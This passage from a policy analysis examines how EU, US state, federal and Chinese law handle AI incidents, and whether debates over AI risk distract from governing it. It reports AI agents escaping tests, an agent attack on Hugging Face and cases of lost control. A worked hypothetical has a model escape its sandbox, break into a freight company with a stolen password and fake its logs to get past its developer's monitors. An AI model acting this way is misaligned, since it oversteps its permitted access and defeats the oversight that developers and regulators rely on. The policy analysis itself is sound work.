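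The Commission can then ask the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Providers risk fines if they refuse access, ignore a required measure or break the underlying duty. Withdrawal is a strong threat against a commercial model, but it would do little about a model that a company runs only inside its own offices outside Europe.

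### The November questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after it got the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another group went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

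On 6 November, the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe.

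OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expect formal proceedings in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone so far.

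The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they begin to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

That reading is awkward because the duty to assess the risk of an escape would start only after the escape. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The case for the exclusion looks even weaker if the model, or a close variant of it, was already on sale in Europe when it escaped from a test. A court may have to decide, and its ruling would matter more for future incidents than any single fine.

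### One break-in, and who has to hear about it

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that a model it was testing has escaped from its sandbox. The model logged in to a freight company's servers with a stolen password and copied some files. Nobody was hurt, and the clean-up will cost the freight company $2 million. The model isn't on sale yet.

In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report this to anyone. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, loss of control and the theft of or tampering with a model's weights, count only if they cause death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, but $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold.

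The last kind is deception. If the model also faked its logs to get past the developer's monitors, the incident might qualify, but only if the test wasn't designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hacking test probably isn't designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. But the developer would judge the risk from its own model, with a strong interest in the answer, and could argue that stealing freight records doesn't make mass death any more likely.

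If the incident did qualify, the developer would have until 16 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois define incidents essentially the same way, so the break-in alone wouldn't count there either. If it did, the 72-hour deadline in both states would fall on Thursday 4 March. The Illinois clock starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait until its investigation is finished. A large developer that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or up to $3 million in total.

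Europe's rules fit the case better, though they may not apply. This model isn't on sale, so the developer would first argue that the AI Act doesn't cover it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so copying Europeans' personal data could be enough. Signatories to the Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which here means by Saturday 6 March. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion, the largest possible fine is €900 million.

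No federal AI statute requires the developer to report the break-in to anyone. The state laws and Article 55 don't require the developer to tell the freight company, even though that company most needs to change its passwords. California's officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention victims, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

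A developer could still get into trouble for staying silent if its published framework promised to disclose such incidents. A public statement that its tests were secure could also be misleading. General laws also apply. California's lawsuit over the July attack, described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws that are much older than frontier models. Under these laws, a judge can order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines.

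A small amendment would fix much of this. If loss of control counted whether or not anyone was injured, the developer would have to report a case like this one to all three states. The developer should also have to warn the victim promptly, unless the police ask it to wait.

### Self-written rules and small fines

Critics say these laws rely too heavily on what developers report about themselves. The developer decides whether an event was an incident. SB 53 can also encourage developers to make vague commitments, because these are harder to break.

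Supporters can reply that the laws make voluntary promises enforceable and make it illegal to lie about them. Whistleblower protection gives California a second source of information, and Illinois will have audits. But the audits check whether a developer follows its own framework, so they won't correct a weak one. New York's power to make rules may be more useful, if the Department of Financial Services uses it to specify what a framework must contain.

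California's $1 million fine is harder to defend. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much about every 18 minutes. Suppose it thinks that reporting an incident would cost it $50 million in lost business, and that it has a 20% chance of being caught if it says nothing. The fine adds an expected cost of $200,000, far too little to change the decision. The European maximum of €900 million would add €180 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the actual fine would be lower, but even a third of the maximum would add an expected €60 million, more than the company would save by staying silent.

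Fines can add up across violations. If 80 of the cases of lost control alleged in California's lawsuit had been reportable incidents that the company concealed, the maximum total fine would be $80 million under SB 53 and $238 million in New York or Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other 79). But most of those cases would probably fail the injury test, so the narrow definition of a reportable incident limits fines as well as reporting.

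### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

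An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but it can't repeal a state's law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently made this argument, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group also disputes a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

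The pressure has worked anyway in some places. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill much like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and plans to bring the bill back.

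The US federal government has no mandatory safety rules for frontier developers. Its testing centre works through voluntary agreements, and the White House Accord has no legal force. New York and California both allow developers to follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state one, but no such standard exists yet, according to Davis Polk.

### Is it really a patchwork?

Technology companies object that they can't follow 50 different sets of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about growth.

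State rules can conflict in ways that a company can't resolve by following the stricter one. Matt Schruers, the association's chief executive, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do so (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Frontier safety law has much less of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and one framework can satisfy all three states. The differences require some extra legal work and some duplicate filings. The burden would grow if every state passed its own version, but so far states have mostly copied one another.

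Schruers also worries that small businesses might leave a state rather than pay to comply, but that concern seems misplaced for these laws. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish seven simple facts with each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents. The requirements increase sharply once revenue passes that threshold. From 2028, Illinois will give a company that crosses it 90 days to hire an auditor, which could be difficult if few qualified firms exist. Even so, a company with the money to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit.

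### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered broader ways to settle the conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year later, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year freeze on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Fiefia said of such a freeze that three years is "a lifetime in AI," and more than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the one in the draft.

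Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Much of it is stronger than the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The very largest would also hire a federally licensed verifier with continuous access to their records. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million.

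The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident, with no stated requirement that anyone be hurt. If the final law did the same, the break-in at the freight company would probably have to be reported to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could challenge an order in a hearing, which companies under informal pressure today do not get, and then in court. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, so the provision would limit the White House's power as well as extend it.

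In return, the original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, calls this a bold bet because the federal replacement might not survive legal review. It also notes that the bill drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, although the bill sets up a channel employees could use to report incidents.

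Trahan has since been rewriting it. Under an outline published on 19 November, the federal rules would become a minimum, and stricter state laws would still apply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

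A federal minimum standard would protect state experiments, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. California's law sets a longer deadline than New York's but, unlike New York's, protects whistleblowers. Comparing the laws provision by provision would make more sense than ranking whole statutes, though it would leave companies with something closer to the patchwork they complain about.

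### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take over in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be introduced again. The new Congress will probably work from Trahan's rewrite.

The Democratic majority is large but not large enough to pass a federal safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted.

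Committees can act sooner because they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine what AI companies disclose about safety incidents. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also wants to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. House leaders of both parties support including chip restrictions in the year-end defence bill. These restrictions may become law before any safety rule, but they govern exports rather than how developers test their models.

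The elections may matter more in the states. Democrats flipped six governorships, giving them 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general doesn't need a frontier AI act to bring a case, as California's lawsuit shows.

### China

China comes closer to requiring approval before release, at least for services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. For this assessment, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for testers to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should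 refuse.

Many of these tests concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful speech. They help check what a chatbot will tell the public but reveal much less about whether an agent might break into a company's computer systems. The Interim Measures also exclude models that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover the freight company case.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, might require a report. They put the duty on whoever operates the affected network. If the freight company were in China and the damage passed the official threshold, it would have to tell the provincial internet regulator within four hours, or within one hour if it ran critical infrastructure. Both deadlines are much shorter than any of the Western ones. But the freight company can report only what it has noticed, and the developer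 may be the only one who knows that an AI model caused the damage.

### Proposals that bind nobody yet

Britain wants its 2027 G20 presidency to produce a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The EU is pressing for a global pact, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board.

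None of these proposals binds a government or a company today. G20 declarations are political promises, and no court would fine a developer for ignoring one. The Canadian board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. It monitors financial risks and recommends standards but can't force its members to adopt them.

Nonbinding standards can become law. The Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold have no legal force of their own, but many countries have written them into binding regulations. A compact on AI could work the same way if it were specific enough to copy. A requirement to "disclose serious incidents" would leave each country to define the term itself. Legislators could use an agreed definition that included escapes in which no one was injured, along with a common deadline for disclosure.

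Governments have also agreed on binding rules quickly after a shock. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross borders. A similar rule for AI could require a government that learns of an escaped agent to warn any country whose systems the agent has entered. The rule would only work if the government learned of the escape, and in California it probably wouldn't learn of a break-in that hurt nobody.

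## Do arguments over whether AI is good or dangerous draw attention away from governing it?

Many critics of the AI debate think it draws attention away from governance, but they disagree about how. Some say that talk of extinction makes people forget about biased software and lost jobs. Some say that the debate ties safety rules to one political party, or that it leads people to argue about what AI will do instead of what its makers must do. Others suspect that AI companies welcome the argument because it postpones regulation. These claims need separate tests, since one can be true when another is false.

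### Abundance, extinction, hype and a race

Supporters of fast development see AI mainly as a source of abundance. NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message* reports that President Trump has called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil or the internet. If he is right, delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to find. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that shares this view, also argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the network's backers as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million together.

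People who see AI as a threat to human survival expect systems that can break into almost anything, transform a field of science very quickly and gain real power. Nobody can yet reliably control such systems, and a serious failure might leave no one able to correct it, so by the time there is proof of the danger, it could be too late to act. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said in September that an estimate of extinction risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", according to an essay in Prospect.

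Those who think AI is overhyped argue that a language model strings together likely words without understanding what they refer to. The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors gave this idea its best-known name, "stochastic parrots", in 2021. People who hold this view still worry about stolen work, lost jobs, misinformation, and the power that companies gain when the public believes AI is almost magical.

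The claim about ability has become less convincing. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* objects that describing models as word predictors leaves out how much they have to learn to predict words well, and that developers now also train them to work through problems step by step. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for almost a century, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. But the worry about corporate power doesn't depend on AI being incapable, and it may be more serious if AI is capable.

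The White House sees AI as a race with China and believes American restraint would give China the lead. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* quotes Trump as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Many people hold more than one of these views. Trump holds the abundance and race views, while some researchers hold the race view out of fear. These researchers think nobody else will build the technology responsibly, so they should build it first. One researcher stopped believing this in September 2026, and the argument that followed is a useful test of all four claims about distraction.

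### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

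*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts had when he resigned from OpenAI.

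On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace and government regulation, a call that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. Two days later, Trump replied with six posts dismissing fear of an AI takeover as a hoax, as Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* recounts. He compared that fear to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia and blamed the "Radical Left". On 29 September, he signed the voluntary accord on controls and audits with six companies.

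A campaign against AI safety advocates also grew quickly. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". All nine predated Coxon's resignation and spiked right after it. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to industry-funded political groups, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or people close to the White House.

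Johnston opposes these groups. The accounts were chosen because keyword searches showed them making the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people with ties to the industry. Some of the most active critics had no known ties, and a few were on the left. Shared funding and similar messages also don't prove that anyone coordinated the campaign.

A commentary in Dossier accepts that most people who warn of catastrophe are sincere, but objects that their solution would put a small, like-minded group in charge. A few approved companies and their favoured evaluators would decide who may build AI, and the term "safety" is vague enough to include limits on which opinions a model may express. This is a serious objection, and evidence that the warnings are sincere doesn't answer it, because a sincere warning can still lead to a bad concentration of power.

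### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to that editorial, also quotes its view that fearmongering about existential risk is "not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has similarly said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. That paper says the usual list of present harms also neglects much of the world outside the rich countries.

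The argument assumes that attention is limited, so people who worry more about extinction should worry less about problems like biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments on 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

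Each participant in the treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read warnings of existential risk, another read about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, and a third read about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. A control group saw no headlines.

Participants then rated statements about AI. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so the second study asked separately how likely a harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings, in points on the scale.

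| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

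The asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing each at the 5% level would produce three or four false positives on average, even if none of the hypotheses were true.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the first study, concern about immediate harms even rose. In the second, it fell by 0.42 points, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), but the third study did not reproduce the drop. The third study's P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is compatible with a small distraction effect but not with a drop as large as 0.42.

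A poll taken in October, after the alarm of September 2026 and weeks of coverage, fits this result. More Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than saw a high risk of extinction (33%), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The evidence contradicts the simplest version of the claim, at least for the concerns people express soon after reading a few headlines. Hoes said cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that long-term worries don't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

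### Hearings, front pages and grants

The experiments don't test institutions, where the limits on attention are much stricter. Someone filling in a survey can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a legislative committee with time for ten hearings can't add an eleventh without dropping one, and an editor has only one front page. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank harms in the first two studies, which comes closer to such a choice, but their published comparison uses the ratings. They also asked about support for AI policies in the second study, but the article doesn't report the effect on those answers.

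*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that these arguments distract individuals, but leaves open whether they affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure well-documented harms.

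The evidence on institutions is fragmentary and mixed. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order, signed the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, has since withdrawn the distraction argument. He said the AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

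Funding followed a similar pattern. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about human extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The yearly amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000. It might have risen further without the headlines, and one grant is weak evidence about funders in general.

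Local politics in 2026 also shows little sign that the debate over whether AI is good or dangerous crowded out other concerns. Gage reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November and went against the industry in 40. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that opponents of new data centres in Georgia mostly mentioned the environment, neighbours' quality of life, and water and electricity. Most of the 41 measures were probably on the ballot before Coxon resigned, so the votes show that local concerns survived the alarm, but not that the alarm left the agenda unchanged.

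The claim that this debate distracts institutions is largely untested. Researchers could test it by counting hearings, articles and grants on each subject before and after a burst of alarm, and comparing the changes with those for a subject the alarm didn't affect.

### Is safety becoming a party badge?

When people support or oppose a safety measure mainly because of who else does, the facts about it matter less, and a politician may reject a sensible audit because the other party wants it. The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* argues that something like this happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack should have alerted people to a real danger, but the polarised reaction left the country less able to deal with it.

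Opinion on AI had already begun to split by party. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Coxon's resignation can't have caused these shifts, because Pew did the survey three months earlier.

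Views on regulation are less divided. In April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and party made no significant difference after accounting for other characteristics (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll in Georgia in October, after the alarm and the backlash, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The party gap was widest in the Georgia poll, but that poll covered one state and asked a different question, so it isn't good evidence of a trend.

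The parties differ more about the speed of AI development than about human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But most people in both parties think it is important for the government to keep AI under human control. A proposal to slow AI down will therefore divide voters more than a proposal to make sure people can switch it off.

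The political right is also divided. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp of religious and populist sceptics who worry about workers, families and the power of technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah, all Republicans, share some of these concerns. A week after Coxon resigned, the right-wing activist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders appeared together to call for more regulation.

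### What do people want the rules to do?

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the best evidence on whether disagreement about AI's dangers changes the rules people want. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers separate the effect of each feature on people's choices.

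People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates how often people chose safety over innovation when the two were paired, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In the other 57%, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time, which is a clear preference, though many still chose innovation.

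The preference for safety was substantially stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity. It was also stronger among those who thought its effects were unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. But perceived risk mainly affected what people wanted the rules to achieve, and had much less effect on who they thought should write them or at what level. Left–right ideology made no significant difference to any of the three choices.

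The argument over danger matters for regulation because it affects how much people will give up for safety, but it seems to have much less effect on whether they want rules at all. Average support for regulating AI was above the midpoint in every country surveyed, from 4.77 out of 7 in India to 5.59 in China, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey offers limited evidence about the badge claim because they described proposals without saying who supported them. A Republican who picks a safety rule in an anonymous survey may turn against the same rule once Trump calls it a left-wing plot. They also didn't assign people's views of risk at random, so some other trait, such as general caution, might explain both the fear and the wish for safety. The survey took place before the Hugging Face attack and the September alarm, so it can't show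 how either changed people's preferences.

### Can a party help a popular cause?

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that partisan support doesn't always hurt a cause, because a party that adopts a popular policy mostly makes itself look better. Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. By this reasoning, safety advocates should welcome any politician with a large audience, including partisan ones.

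That may work for a vote on a single popular measure, but is less reassuring for outside checks that must survive changes of government. Johnston found that attacks on METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face incident, were one of the nine lines of criticism. An evaluator's report is useful only if people who dislike its conclusions still believe it. If one party comes to see METR as an opponent, only the other party will believe its reports, whether they are reassuring or alarming. In July, Leicht warned in *The Flood* of a related danger, that employees of AI companies, who were about to become very rich, could provoke a backlash against the whole subject if they poured money into the few existing safety groups.

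There is therefore some evidence for the badge claim among politicians and activists. In Utah, White House opposition helped defeat a Republican's safety bill. There is much less evidence for the claim among voters, since majorities in both parties still want rules. Even Trump objected partly to the label. Fifteen days after he called the fears a hoax, he signed a voluntary accord that included outside audits, under the name "Super Intelligence".

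### Forecasts in place of rules

Some critics also complain that people argue about what AI will do when they should be deciding what to require of its makers. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in *Prospect* that regulation built around "a future fantasy" neglects the technology that already exists. Bender argues that journalists treat people in the industry as credible experts whether they promise paradise or predict doom, but label its critics merely as "sceptics".

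*Prospect* describes a television interview from the day after Coxon resigned, in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate reasonable and the presenter could only say "Wow". A number like 10% is easy to repeat but very hard to check. Viewers also can't learn from it which test a company should run or who should be able to stop a model.

Some decisions do depend on such a number. As an invented example, suppose that a one-year pause would cost $500 billion and halve the probability *p* of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The pause is worth its cost if:

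0.5 × *p* × $100 trillion > $0.5 trillion

The case for the pause holds when the probability *p* is above 1%, so Hubinger would easily accept it, while someone who put *p* at 0.1% would reject it. They can't settle the disagreement without discussing the forecast. Dismissing AI as overhyped also relies on a prediction, that models won't soon be able to do much harm. Transformer argues that people on the left who ignore AI's growing abilities are giving up their say in what happens to it.

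Coxon combined forecasts with demands. In his posts, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on pace. He also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Others soon took up the demand. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

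But a call to "slow down" doesn't specify which training runs count, who checks them or what happens to a company that cheats. An editorial in The National about the same events offered something closer to what an official could turn into rules. It called for systems to be tested before deployment, monitored afterwards and fitted with ways to stop them.

Both sides have good examples, but neither has shown what usually happens, so this version of the argument is untested for now. A fair test would count how many news stories and legislators' questions, in a large sample, concern probabilities and how many concern specific duties. If the share about duties fell after each widely reported forecast, Stilgoe would have a strong case.

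### Who gains from the talk?

Geoff Mulgan, a British policy scholar, thinks AI companies encourage the argument on purpose. In order to raise money, their leaders have to say that AI will transform the world. But if they are right, it is hard to see why private companies should be trusted to guide it. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, describes seven moves that companies use to escape this problem:

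- *Distract*: fund ethics centres and tests of models as a substitute for laws.
- *Amplify*: talk about extinction, so that journalists and politicians spend less time on facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright.
- *Mystify*: describe AI as a kind of magic that will solve everything.
- *Feint*: call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
- *Co-opt*: place friendly people in and around government.
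- *Threaten*: warn that investment will leave any country with strict rules.
- *Block*: oppose any new institution strong enough to challenge the companies.

Mulgan supports this with lobbying figures. Around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Events in September also look like a diversion. AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the companies had been demanding binding federal oversight, then signed a 308-word voluntary accord. They may have had little choice, though, since Trump had just rejected binding rules.

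The essay makes a weaker case that the strategy works. Lobbying records show that companies try to influence laws, but not that talk of extinction helps them do it. Mulgan also understates what governments have done. The essay, published on 20 August, says that the EU's only institution for regulating AI is a Spanish agency, but the European Commission had been able to enforce rules on general-purpose models since 2 August.

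Critics on the right accuse the same companies of the opposite, talking about catastrophe to bring about rules, because expensive compliance keeps smaller rivals out. According to AI Central, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has described the safety campaign as a way to build a moat around the leading companies. In The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump instead asks when an industry's leaders ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If the rules really were that harsh, the leaders' support for them would be some evidence of sincerity. Trump isn't neutral either, since he has bought millions of dollars' worth of technology shares.

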